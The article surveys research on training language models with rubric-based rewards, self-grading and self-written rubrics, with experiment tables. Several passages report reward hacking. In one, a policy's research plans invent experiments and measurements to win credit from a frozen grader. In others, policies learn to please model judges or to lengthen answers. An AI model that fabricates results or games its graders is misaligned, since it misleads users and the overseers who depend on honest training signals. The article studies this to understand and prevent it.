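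The last column of the table contains the most awkward result. Claude judged that the trained models' plans met more criteria in medicine (43.5% against 38.8%) and on arXiv (27.9% against 24.1%), yet it preferred the original model's plan in over 70% of direct comparisons. The same judge can evidently find that a plan meets more criteria and still consider it worse overall.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these preferences, because the jury agreed only weakly with the experts where both judged the same plans. On the machine-learning goals, the jury's majority chose the same plan as the experts' majority 69.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

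$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts kept their overall tendencies but chose independently. Kappa corrects for this expected agreement because a judge that always picked the trained model would often match the experts without reading the plans. The jury's kappa was 0.297, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 alone did better (0.441), Gemini slightly worse (0.269), and Claude barely better than chance (0.076). These values are uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Disagreement among the experts also limits how high kappa can go, because their majority vote is partly luck and no judge can reliably predict it.

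The gains in medicine and on arXiv are therefore plausible but much less secure than the gain in machine learning. Two of the three jurors preferred the trained plans in both fields, including the juror that agreed best with the experts. The model trained on medical papers also improved by about 16% on machine learning and 17% on arXiv, where it did better than the model trained on arXiv papers. This suggests that the models learned general planning habits rather than facts about a field. Goel and colleagues suspect that arXiv papers make poorer training material because nobody has reviewed them. The medical model also trained for longer than the arXiv model, 140 steps versus 100, which could account for part of the difference.

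### Which parts of the reward mattered

To see which parts of the method were necessary, the researchers removed individual parts and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, without them. The 30-billion-parameter model did the grading during training, so these runs are not self-grading. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the results on goals that the researchers had set aside for such tests.

| Training | Criteria met |
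|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Full method | 29.7% |
| With a KL penalty added | 23.3% |
| General guidelines only, without the ten criteria | 20.9% |
| Ten criteria only, without the guidelines | 19.8% |
| Without selecting the best example from each paper | 28.8% |

Removing either the criteria or the guidelines roughly halved the gain. The test somewhat favours the full method because Claude scored the plans with the same combination of criteria and guidelines, so Goel and colleagues also had the three jurors compare plans directly, without the rubric. The jurors preferred the full method to the guidelines alone in 63.4% of comparisons and to the criteria alone in 69.1%.

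Feasibility was the exception, as the jurors considered the full method's plan more feasible in only 16.2% of comparisons with guidelines-only training and 28.6% with criteria-only training. The structure of the reward probably explains much of this. Ten criteria each call for something in the plan, so the policy can raise its reward by adding components. The guideline on cost should discourage this, but the grader applies it to one criterion at a time, checking only whether a cheaper solution would satisfy that criterion. Ten parts that are each reasonable can therefore add up to more work than a graduate student could finish.

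Giving the grader the reference solution helped a little. When the 4-billion-parameter model graded itself, the score was 21.7% with the solution and 20.0% without it.

More surprisingly, the KL penalty, which developers often use to limit reward hacking, lowered the final score. Claude also judged that the plans became less specific during training with the penalty, but not without it. The researchers read plans from the run without the penalty and saw no obvious reward hacking. They also left the penalty out of the main experiment, but they report no run of the larger model with it, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented what happened there. *PaperGym*, which also trains models against frozen copies of themselves, uses a KL penalty to prevent excessive drift.

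### A rising reward and worse plans

During the main run on machine-learning goals, Goel and colleagues scored the plans with both the frozen copy and Claude Sonnet 4. The two scores rose together until about step 120, when the frozen copy's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. If each batch held 64 goals, the policy had trained on each goal only about once by then.

The graders list the guidelines that each plan violates, so the researchers could see where the two graders disagreed. As training went on, the frozen copy rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude's rating. Plans initially violated the guideline on specific detail most often. Both graders recorded improvement on it until about step 140, after which only the frozen copy did. Plans also became more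 complete, were better justified and had fewer overlooked flaws, and they improved slightly in consistency and ethics.

For the tool-documentation goal, the untrained model proposed to record how language models use each tool and correct any documentation that proved misleading. Claude judged that this plan met four of the ten criteria. It gave no credit for trial and error because the system only observed and never experimented. The plan from step 100 added a small language model that makes trial calls to each tool and logs the outcome, and Claude credited this plan with six criteria. The later plan also gave every tool its own permanently running software agent, and GPT-5 and Gemini both marked it down for the cost.

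By step 180, the plan reported results, including that removing one component lowered the success rate by 18% to 32% and that documentation for 50 tools had become 41% more accurate over six months. At step 260, it described a trial with 120 tools and more than 30 million model calls, with a significance level and ratings from five human annotators. The model can only write text, so none of this had happened. Claude credited the step 180 plan with two criteria and the step 260 plan with one, compared with three for a plan from step 40. These are single plans, so the exact counts mean little, but the writing clearly changed.

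The policy's prompt prohibited claiming any experiments or results, but the grader's instructions did not include this rule. They asked for detail and warned the grader not to believe a plan that merely claimed to meet the guidelines, but an invented measurement looks like the kind of detail that the second guideline rewards. Goel and colleagues think it possible that invented measurements influenced the frozen grader. In terms of the earlier derivation, precise-looking numbers raised the false-credit rate for plans that contained them, and GRPO reinforced the habit of including them.

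The length limit may also have shaped the result. The plan from step 40 is written in ordinary paragraphs, while the one from step 260 is a single block of numbered fragments, full of arrows, abbreviations and percentages. A policy that cannot earn more reward by writing more words can still fit more claims into the same number of words, which makes a plan harder to read. The experts already found the plans from step 100 slightly less clear than the originals.

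Freezing the grader did not prevent reward hacking. The frozen copy could not learn that invented results deserve no credit, so inventing them kept working until training ended. Motwani and colleagues saw the same pattern with a fixed rubric for fiction.

In Ant Group's experiment, by contrast, training against a frozen copy produced a large gain as measured by an outside grader. The difference may be due to the type of criteria. Many HealthBench criteria ask whether an answer mentions a particular fact or question, which is hard to fake. Meta's grader also had to decide whether each part of a plan was detailed, justified and efficient, and a confident style can influence those judgements much more easily.

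The researchers used Claude's scores to choose the model from step 100 for the human study. That choice seems sensible, although Claude's preferences matched the experts' poorly. The experts didn't evaluate plans from later steps, so the study shows only that the plans at step 100 were better than the original ones, not that step 100 was the best place to stop.

Outside models did more in this experiment than the term self-grading suggests. Llama wrote the rubrics, and Claude selected them and determined when to stop training, much as Claude 2 had helped Yuan and colleagues decide when to stop in 2024. Goel and colleagues argue that self-grading is worth studying because the developers of the most capable models have no stronger grader available. Those developers would also have no stronger model to determine when to stop, and the researchers accept that human experts would have to do it.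 Their own expert study took 225 hours to compare two versions of one model, and repeating it every 20 steps up to step 260 would take nearly 3,000. But anyone who read a few plans from step 180 would have caught the worst of the problem, because the plans included results of experiments that never took place.

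## What a stronger teacher adds

Besides writing rubrics and deciding when to stop training, a stronger model can act as a teacher in three ways. It can grade the policy's answers throughout training, with its verdicts used as the reward. It can grade a limited number of answers once, from which the self-grader learns to give the same verdicts. Or it can write example answers for the policy to imitate. In Ant Group's medical experiment, replacing the self-grader with GPT-4.1 would have required nearly 1.8 million verdicts, whereas teaching the self-grader took only 1,000 samples that GPT-4.1 had already graded.

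### Verdicts as rewards

In the smaller runs of Meta's research-plan experiment, Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model once with itself as the grader and once with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader. Both runs used a KL penalty. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training, 21.7% after training with self-grading, and 23.3% after training with the larger grader. The gain was therefore 9.7 points with self-grading and 11.3 points with the larger grader.

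Goel and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.6 points to the stronger grader, but that run lasted 200 steps and the self-graded run only 100. The extra training could explain the whole difference, or it could have hidden a larger one if the policy had begun to exploit its grader by then. The margins of error are 0.8 and 0.9 points. Removing the KL penalty made four times as much difference as changing the grader. Neither grader was close to Claude in ability, so the comparison shows little about the effect of a teacher much more capable than the policy.

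A cleaner test would train one policy on the same prompts and rubrics for the same number of steps, once with a copy of itself as the grader and once with a much stronger model. Such an experiment is hard to find for rubric rewards, but several others come close. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B to follow instructions and varied only the grader. They used a 32-billion-parameter model (the same size as the policy), the much larger Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet. The resulting policies were comparable.

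Their rubrics may explain why the grader mattered so little. Zhang and colleagues try to write criteria that contain all the knowledge needed to apply them. A grader can apply "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" by finding that explanation in the answer, but it would need to know the science to apply "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands". The criteria depended on stronger models. Four teacher models wrote reference answers, and Qwen3-235B turned the differences between the teachers' answers and the policy's into criteria, so the teachers' knowledge reached the policy through the rubric.

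The choice of grader can matter a good deal when criteria leave more to its judgment. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, separately with each of five outside graders. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best grader produced about twice the gain of the worst.

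Some graders also encouraged much longer answers than others. In a separate test that cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, scored only 0.208, compared with 0.266 for the untrained model. About 97% of the trained policy's answers hit the limit. But the same grader did well in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), in which Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained Qwen2.5-7B on science prompts. The model met 39.2% of the rubric with gpt-oss-120b as grader and 36.3% with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine the difference was smaller, 36.7% against 35.5%.

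*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that graders that reason before giving a verdict did substantially better in controlled runs than graders that do not. One policy based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained with a reasoning grader outscored several frontier models on Arena-Hard. The policy probably learned to please model judges in general, since such a small model is unlikely to write better than frontier models. If so, a better grader can also teach a policy more effective ways to deceive other graders.

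In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model wrote feedback on its own attempts at tasks with reference solutions and trained on its corrections, which raised its success rate from 23.7% to 29.8%. With feedback from a separately trained verifier instead, the rate reached 31.2%. The model's own feedback achieved about four-fifths of the gain from the verifier's feedback, close to the share in Meta's comparison. However, this training used written feedback instead of rubric scores.

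### Verdicts as lessons for the grader

Ye and colleagues took 1,000 verdicts that GPT-4.1 had given in earlier evaluations, each on whether an answer met a particular criterion, and rewarded the model for matching these verdicts. This training alone raised the grading macro-F1 of Qwen3-8B from 0.627 to 0.651 and that of Qwen3-32B from 0.670 to 0.684.

Each model closed about a third of its gap with GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B's gain was almost three times the 0.005 it got as a side effect of rubric training with a frozen grader. The trained 8B model was still a worse grader than the untrained 32B model.

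The researchers next tested whether a better grader would produce better answers. They mixed the graded samples with the 4,000 medical conversations and increased the batch from 32 items to 40, so that each step still included about as many conversations as before. The policy now wrote answers and graded them against the rubrics, and also practised grading on GPT-4.1's samples. Grading improved further in both models, although Qwen3-32B later began to overfit, learning the particular samples at the expense of grading in general.

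Adding the graded samples raised Qwen3-8B's score on HealthBench Hard from 0.354 to 0.380 but lowered Qwen3-32B's, by an amount the paper shows only in a graph. Ye and colleagues suspect that the larger model already graded well enough to train itself, so the second task only interfered with the first. They recommend training stronger models on the rubrics alone.

Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for both effects is weak. By the earlier rough estimate, the difference between two HealthBench Hard scores has a standard error of up to 0.018, so the 8B model's gain of 0.026 could be due to chance. If the earlier evaluations included HealthBench Hard, the model would also have seen some of the test's criteria during training.

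The 8B training was also unstable, collapsing after about 600 steps as the model began to repeat itself, while the 32B training remained stable. Ye and colleagues do not make clear which 8B run collapsed. It was probably the mixed one, because ten passes through 1,000 samples would take only about 310 steps. If so, the score of 0.380 presumably comes from before the collapse, and the gain depends on stopping training in time.

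Qwen3-32B assigned all these HealthBench Hard scores. It is a more lenient grader than GPT-4.1, so the 8B scores can't be compared with GPT-4.1's scores in the main experiment. The choice of grader may also have disadvantaged the mixed 32B run. GPT-4.1's verdicts moved that policy's grading away from the standard of the original Qwen3-32B, which then graded its answers. Some of the drop could therefore come from a difference in standards, and grading with GPT-4.1 could have ruled this out.

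*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* supports the idea that weaker graders gain more from a teacher. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on GPT-4o's verdicts. On a test of general instructions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's agreement with GPT-4o rose from 51.8% to 90.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 88.8% to 84.6%. Both models improved on a test of science answers, the smaller one by far more.

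They also found a cheaper way to use a teacher's verdicts. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On the science test, the 1.7B model's written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.443 against GPT-4o's, while a probe on the same unchanged model had 0.835. The model's activations evidently contained much of the information needed to grade, but its written verdicts didn't reflect it. The probe used for training needed 500 answers graded by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43.

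Xie and colleagues then used the probes as graders to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had a rubric score of 0.232 before training. None of these runs used self-grading, but they show that a grader's accuracy can be only loosely related to how well the resulting policy performs.

| Grader | Macro-F1 against GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
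| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy trained with the most accurate probe performed worst. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly full marks, which left GRPO little difference between scores to learn from. GPT-4o both taught the probes and scored the policies, so part of each gain may come from learning to satisfy GPT-4o. However, in a blind comparison of 100 answers, members of the research team preferred the best policy to the untrained model 72 times.

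### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to learn from examples, trains a model to predict each word of a given answer. Ye et al. and Goel et al. tried it before turning to reinforcement learning, and in both cases the model got much worse.

| | Ant Group | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
| Source of the examples | "Ideal completions" in HealthBench | Llama 4 Maverick, from published papers |
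| Grader of the results | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Score before | 0.1988 | 12.0% |
| Score after fine-tuning | 0.0004 | 3.4% |

The Ant Group result is for answers the model gave without reasoning first. HealthBench subtracts points for negative criteria, so answers that score near zero may still have earned some points. Ye and colleagues do not say who wrote the ideal completions, so it is unclear whether this counts as learning from a stronger model. They attribute the failure to examples that contain the final answer but not the reasoning that leads to it.

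At Meta the teacher was Llama, and its solutions were mediocre. Claude judged that they met 24.1% of the criteria. Llama was given the whole paper but wrote vague summaries that left out important details. Even so, its solutions met twice as many criteria as the untrained policy's plans, so poor quality alone can't explain why imitating them reduced the score to 3.4%. Goel and colleagues observed that the fine-tuned model copied the style of the solutions, down to the first word, but stopped meeting requirements stated in the goal.

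The training objective makes this kind of failure likely. Fine-tuning gives the same weight to predicting a stock opening phrase as to predicting the choice of experiment, and the opening phrase is much easier to learn. The model also trains only on the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own sentences, including its mistakes, which it must do when it writes on its own. A rubric reward avoids both problems because it scores what the model itself wrote. With self-grading, the same 4B model came close to Llama's own score. These two failures don't rule out learning from better examples, particularly ones that include reasoning.

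### Teaching with the rubric instead of a grader

In a June 2026 paper, Rezaei and colleagues use the rubric without a stronger model or a grader. They begin with two copies of one model, a student and a teacher that never changes. The student sees only the prompt, while the teacher also sees the rubric and an instruction to satisfy it without mentioning it.

The student writes an answer. At every position in it, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

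$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q,\, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid q,\, R,\, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here q is the prompt, R the rubric, y_{<t} the student's text before position t, and T the length of the answer. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. The method caps D.

For the user whose father has a tight chest, the student might write "the best thing to do now is to" and then give the word "call" a probability of 10%, while the teacher, which has read the criterion about emergency services, gives it 70%. If all other words count as one alternative, D is about 0.21, so training pushes the student strongly towards "call". Where the rubric makes no difference to the next word, D is near 0 and training changes little. GRPO, by contrast, gives the whole answer a single advantage,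 regardless of which words contributed to it.

The method can work only if the rubric changes what the model writes. When the four tested Qwen models were given the rubric, they satisfied 43 to 46 percentage points more of it in medicine and 31 to 35 more in science. After training, the student achieved about a fifth of that gain in medicine and a ninth in science without seeing the rubric. A large gap is unavoidable, because no student can guess everything a physician will ask for.

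Rezaei and colleagues compared the method with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's grader and GPT-5.4 to score the results. The figures for claims come from Qwen2.5-7B at the end of its medical training. A language model extracted the factual claims from 300 sets of answers and checked them.

| | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in medicine, percentage points | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Average gain in science, percentage points | 4.5 | 4.9 |
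| Calls to a grader in medical training | about 1 million | none |
| Factual claims per answer (15.8 before training) | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| False claims (30.5% before training) | 45.1% | 35.1% |

The researchers treat the gains as equal, since most are from single runs. The models differed more in how many false claims they made. An answer from the GRPO-trained model contained roughly 17, compared with 9 after self-distillation and 5 before any training. A model checked the claims, so the exact numbers may be off. Self-distillation may also encourage guessing. A teacher that has read the correct dose in the rubric will state it confidently, and on a new prompt the student may copy that confidence without knowing the dose.

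Examples were again less useful than criteria. When the teacher was given a good answer instead of the rubric, the 7B student's best score in medicine was 34.0%, compared with 36.8% with the rubric. The model itself had written that answer using the rubric. A single answer shows only one way to satisfy a rubric, and it may miss some criteria.

GPT-4o-mini is an outside grader, so it is still unclear how self-distillation compares with self-grading. A self-grader can reward a good answer that neither the student nor the teacher would normally write, if the policy happens to produce one. In self-distillation, the student can only approach what its teacher would write, but it learns from every token and does not depend on the model's ability to grade.

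## Models that also write their own rubrics

In most of the systems so far, the criteria came from physicians, a company's data team, a stronger model or, in Meta's experiment, published papers. If the policy also writes the criteria, there is no such outside standard. If a model hasn't learned that an hour of chest tightness can be an emergency, it is unlikely to write a criterion about calling for help, so its own grading can't correct answers that leave this out. Training then needs another way to determine which criteria are worth using.

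Three systems from 2026 solve this in different ways. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an answer key. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses the order in which the policy wrote its answers, and *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting model's own ranking of the policy's answers.

| System | What training updates | What stays frozen | What makes a criterion useful |
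|---|---|---|---|
| RLCER (February) | One model, which solves problems and writes criteria | A separate grader | Attempts that meet it tend to reach the right answer |
| EvoLM (May) | One model, which answers prompts and writes rubrics | A smaller grader | It leads the grader to score newer answers above older ones |
| SERPO (July) | The policy only | Two copies of the starting model, one writing rubrics and one grading | It agrees with the grader's ranking of past answers |

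### Criteria tested against an answer key

Sheng and colleagues at ByteDance developed RLCER, which trains a model on mathematics problems. Its criteria apply to the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. The model first attempts a problem several times. Under a different instruction, the same model then reads the problem and one attempt and writes criteria, such as avoiding tangents, each with a point value. The frozen grader decides which attempts meet each criterion.

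A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the right answer. For example, if four of eight attempts are correct, and three of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. An attempt earns up to 1 for the criteria it meets, plus 1 for a correct final answer or minus 1 for a wrong one. For writing criteria, the model earns the share of them that count, plus a reward for correct formatting.

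To test whether the criteria are useful on their own, Sheng and colleagues removed the final-answer reward in one run. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME25, still rose steadily. In a control run with random rewards between 0 and 1, accuracy did not improve and dropped suddenly at around step 200, so not just any reward would have produced the gain.

However, the run without outcome rewards still used the answer key to select the criteria. In the example above, 75% of correct attempts and 25% of wrong ones meet the criterion, so rewarding it indirectly rewards correct answers. Even a meaningless criterion can have this effect, because the system tests criteria on the same attempts that it then rewards. If 8 of 16 attempts are correct and 8 meet an irrelevant criterion, the correlation exceeds 0.2 by chance 31% of the time. In those cases, the correct attempts again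 earn more. A control with meaningless criteria that had to pass the same test would show how much the content of the criteria matters.

With both rewards, the 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 1.3 points higher across seven benchmarks than the same model trained on final answers alone. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether the approach works on tasks without an answer key.

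### Newer answers against older ones

EvoLM, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, needs no answer key. Qwen3-8B first trains on its answers for 50 steps, using its own rubrics and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the grader. It then trains on writing rubrics for 50 steps, and the cycle repeats. In the rubric phase, the system pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and assumes that the current one is better. The model writes several rubrics from the prompt alone, and the grader scores both answers with each. A rubric's reward is

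$$R = 0.7\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) + 0.3\,F$$

where s_new and s_old are the two scores and F is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.51, while one that leads to equal scores earns 0.30.

This training made the rubrics more concrete. The share of criteria with specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a prompt about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five criteria worth 20% each, such as applying the perimeter formula correctly. After training, it put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144, which even a grader that can't follow the derivation can check. But the model supplies the expected answer itself, and if that answer is wrong, the rubric will reward the policy for giving it.

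Li and colleagues compared EvoLM's rubrics with GPT-4.1's, using the same 1.7-billion-parameter grader for both. On RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, the grader was right 46.0% of the time with EvoLM's rubrics and 36.6% with GPT-4.1's. On pairs of answers to HealthBench prompts, the grader's ranking matched the ranking from the physicians' rubrics 58.4% of the time with EvoLM's rubrics and 52.5% with GPT-4.1's. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

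These results show which rubrics work better with a very small grader. GPT-4.1's criteria may require judgement that such a grader lacks, and a larger grader might use them better. Li and colleagues did try larger graders, but only to compare EvoLM's rubrics with those of the untrained Qwen3-8B.

They also used each set of rubrics to train a policy.

| Test | GPT-4.1's rubrics | Untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics | EvoLM |
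|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 66.7 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 58.7 | 73.7 | 86.2 |
| Average of the other 11 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended answers) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 42.2 |

HumanEval+ accounts for most of EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics and more than half of its lead over the untrained model's rubrics. But scores on HumanEval+ varied a lot between similar runs. Another policy, trained by the method of *Rubrics as Rewards* with GPT-4.1's rubrics and the same small grader, scored 77.4. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the twelve benchmarks that tests open-ended writing, EvoLM did worse than both alternatives. These results are therefore little evidence that training a model to write rubrics improves open-ended answers, where rubrics are most needed.

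### Are newer answers better?

EvoLM's rubric training depends on the assumption that newer answers are better, so it rewards criteria that track what has changed, whether or not the change is an improvement. Suppose the newer answer is better in 60% of pairs but longer in 90%. A rubric that always scores the better answer 0.5 higher gives the newer answer an average margin of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10. A rubric that always scores the longer answer 0.5 higher gives the newer answer an average margin of 0.40. Training would then favour the rubric about length, and the next policy phase would make answers longer still.

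*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated EvoLM's schedule and tested the policy at steps 500 and 1,000. Its average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. At that rate, answers written 100 steps apart would differ by about 0.04 points, so in the second half of training an answer's age is almost no indication of its quality on these tests. The newer answers may have improved in ways that the benchmarks, which mostly have fixed answers, don't measure.

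Li and colleagues also tried pairs that don't depend on age. In one version, the model guessed the question from a good answer, then answered the guessed question to produce the worse answer. In another, the model wrote the better answer when given a rubric. Both versions led to policies that averaged 68.6, close to the 69.3 for pairs of newer and older answers. A mixture of all three kinds gave 67.8. The paper describes the mixture as the default in one place but marks the age-based pairs as the main run in another. The assumption that newer answers are better therefore seems to contribute little to EvoLM's results.

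### An archive of good, normal and bad answers

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba, designed SERPO for a model that has only a set of prompts and its own answers to them. The frozen rubric writer drafts a first rubric from each prompt. Then, each time the prompt comes up in training, SERPO goes through the following steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers, and the frozen grader estimates the probability that each answer meets each criterion. A weighted average of these probabilities gives each answer a provisional score.
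2. SERPO saves three answers as good, normal and bad, choosing the three whose scores are furthest apart. The archive holds the answers from the last three visits, nine in all.
3. On every third visit, the rubric writer reads the archive and proposes up to five criteria that explain why some answers are better than others.
4. SERPO calculates the usefulness of each criterion and uses it as the criterion's weight in the reward. It deletes a criterion that stays among the least useful quarter for three rounds in a row.

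The usefulness of a criterion is

$$d = 4\,\mathrm{Var}(z) \times \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{C - D}{P}\right)$$

Here z is the criterion's score for each archived answer, and P is the number of pairs of answers from different groups. C is the number of pairs in which the answer from the better group scores clearly higher, and D is the number in which it scores clearly lower. If a criterion gives every good answer 1, every normal one 0.5 and every bad one 0, its usefulness is 0.67. A criterion that every answer meets has a usefulness of 0, but SERPO sets a minimum weight of 0.01.

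This is circular, because the grader used the current rubric to decide which answers were good. A new criterion gains weight when its results match those of the old ones. The test therefore measures consistency with the starting model's judgement, and the process uses no outside information.

The reported HealthBench gains were measured more independently, because GPT-5.1 graded the answers with the physicians' rubrics, and SERPO used neither that model nor those rubrics in training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Lengths are averages over three benchmarks, relative to the untrained model.

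| Training | HealthBench score | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 1.00 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 1.38 |
| SERPO, first rubric kept throughout | 43.5 | 2.29 |
| SERPO, rubric writer also trained | 43.8 | 1.94 |
| SERPO, grader also trained | 43.2 | 1.76 |
| No rubric, reward for claims that at least half of the answers share | 43.7 | – |
| Larger grader with the physicians' rubrics | 56.1 | – |

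A larger policy, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 44.7 to 65.3 with SERPO and to 68.4 with the larger grader and the physicians' rubrics. SERPO achieved 74% of the gain that outside supervision produced in the smaller model and 87% in the larger one, even though the outside supervision used the same criteria that GPT-5.1 later applied.

These are large gains for a model with no outside criteria, but GPT-5.1 tested the policies on the same 500 conversations they had trained on. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the policies had not trained on, the gains were only 0.9 and 1.5 points. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, they were 2.7 and 4.9 points. Wang and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each policy, which reduces chance variation in the test but not in the training.

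The model's first rubrics were not much use without updates. A policy trained with the first rubric throughout did no better on HealthBench than one trained, without a rubric, to repeat the claims that most of its answers shared. Putting a self-written rubric in the prompt, with no training, lowered the score to 27.1, or to 32.1 if the rubric had gone through SERPO's updates. This makes sense, since criteria drawn from the model's own knowledge add no new information. SERPO's gain probably comes from comparing varied answers and reinforcing the better ones.

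Training the rubric writer or the grader made the results worse. Ant Group's live grader, by contrast, did slightly better than its frozen one, but it applied a fixed set of physicians' criteria. Keeping either the rubric or the grader fixed may be safer than letting both change.

### How rubrics wear out

A criterion that every answer meets cannot affect the advantage, so a rubric becomes less useful for training as the policy learns to meet it. Sheng and colleagues saw this in RLCER when they removed the rubric writer's reward for valid criteria. The policy earned more and more of the reasoning reward, but the correlation between meeting the criteria and reaching the right answer stayed flat. When they kept the reward for valid criteria, the correlation rose and the reasoning reward became harder to earn.

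A fixed rubric seems to do more harm the more often the policy trains on it. Keeping the first rubric lowered SERPO's HealthBench score by 6.3 points and made the answers much longer. In EvoLM, training the rubric writer first and then freezing it lowered scores by only about one point on average. SERPO went through the same 500 prompts 30 times, whereas EvoLM's policy trained on about 32,000 prompts from a collection of 271,000, so it would rarely have been graded against the same rubric twice. The quality of the criteria also matters, since Ant Group's policies improved over ten passes through the physicians' fixed rubrics.

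Regular updates did not prevent the problem in EvoLM. When Chen and colleagues repeated its schedule, all the answers received the same reward for 27% to 32% of prompts up to step 800, which makes every advantage zero for those prompts. The share rose to 44% at step 1,000.

The RACE system updates its rubric writer when rewards no longer distinguish between answers. If the answers to a prompt receive nearly equal rewards, RACE checks whether the answers are similar. It ignores them if they are, but if they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the prompt for rubric training. That training begins when too many prompts have uniformly high scores and ends when the new rubrics stop improving.

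In the later stages of training, 22% to 25% of prompts still had equal rewards. RACE's policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. The average was also 71.3 with RACE's selection of prompts but a fixed schedule, so the timing of updates seems to matter. But none of the eight benchmarks tests open-ended writing.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that an outdated rubric can be worse than none. The researchers studied agents, language models that use tools to complete tasks. They improved the agent's harness (the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model) without changing the model's weights. In each round, the model turned recurring mistakes in failed tasks into criteria. A grader then checked the agent's behaviour against these criteria without seeing whether the task had succeeded. The system used the ten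 criteria that best accounted for the current failures to guide its next changes to the harness, and it kept a change only if it improved results on separate validation tasks.

| Version | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.2% |
| Changes guided by updated criteria | 53.7% |
| Changes without a rubric | 45.8% |
| Changes guided by the first rubric | 44.4% |

The researchers suggest that old criteria keep prompting changes to fix problems that earlier changes have already solved. With the first rubric, success on knowledge work fell from the original agent's 40% to 34%, but success on software engineering rose from 50.0% to 55.6%. The result may not fully apply to reinforcement learning, where a criterion mostly stops having an effect once the problem it targets is solved, instead of prompting unnecessary changes.

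### Easy criteria and irrelevant ones

A model that writes its own rubric might make it easier to satisfy. These reinforcement learning systems all discourage this by basing a criterion's value on how well it separates answers rather than on how high the answers score, so a criterion that every answer meets adds nothing to the rubric writer's reward. The falling reasoning reward in RLCER suggests that this works.

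Irrelevant criteria are harder to rule out. A criterion such as "Uses numbered sections" may separate answers about chest pain very well but have nothing to do with whether the advice is safe. RLCER and *When the Critic Falls Behind* can reject many such criteria because they can compare them with outside results. SERPO has a narrower safeguard. Once a prompt's rubric is full, SERPO rejects new criteria whose scores correlate too strongly with answer length. This may be one reason its answers grew less than those of the other versions.

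RACE's rubric training is more exposed to grading errors. It takes the answers with the highest and lowest scores under the old rubric and rewards a new rubric for separating them in the same direction. Suppose the old rubric gave them 0.81 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives 0.85 and 0.80 receives the maximum reward, and one that reverses those scores receives the maximum penalty, even if the old order was due to chance in the grading. If the old scores were equal, a tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better. The training therefore favors rubrics that sharpen the old one's distinctions, and it cannot detect when those distinctions are wrong.

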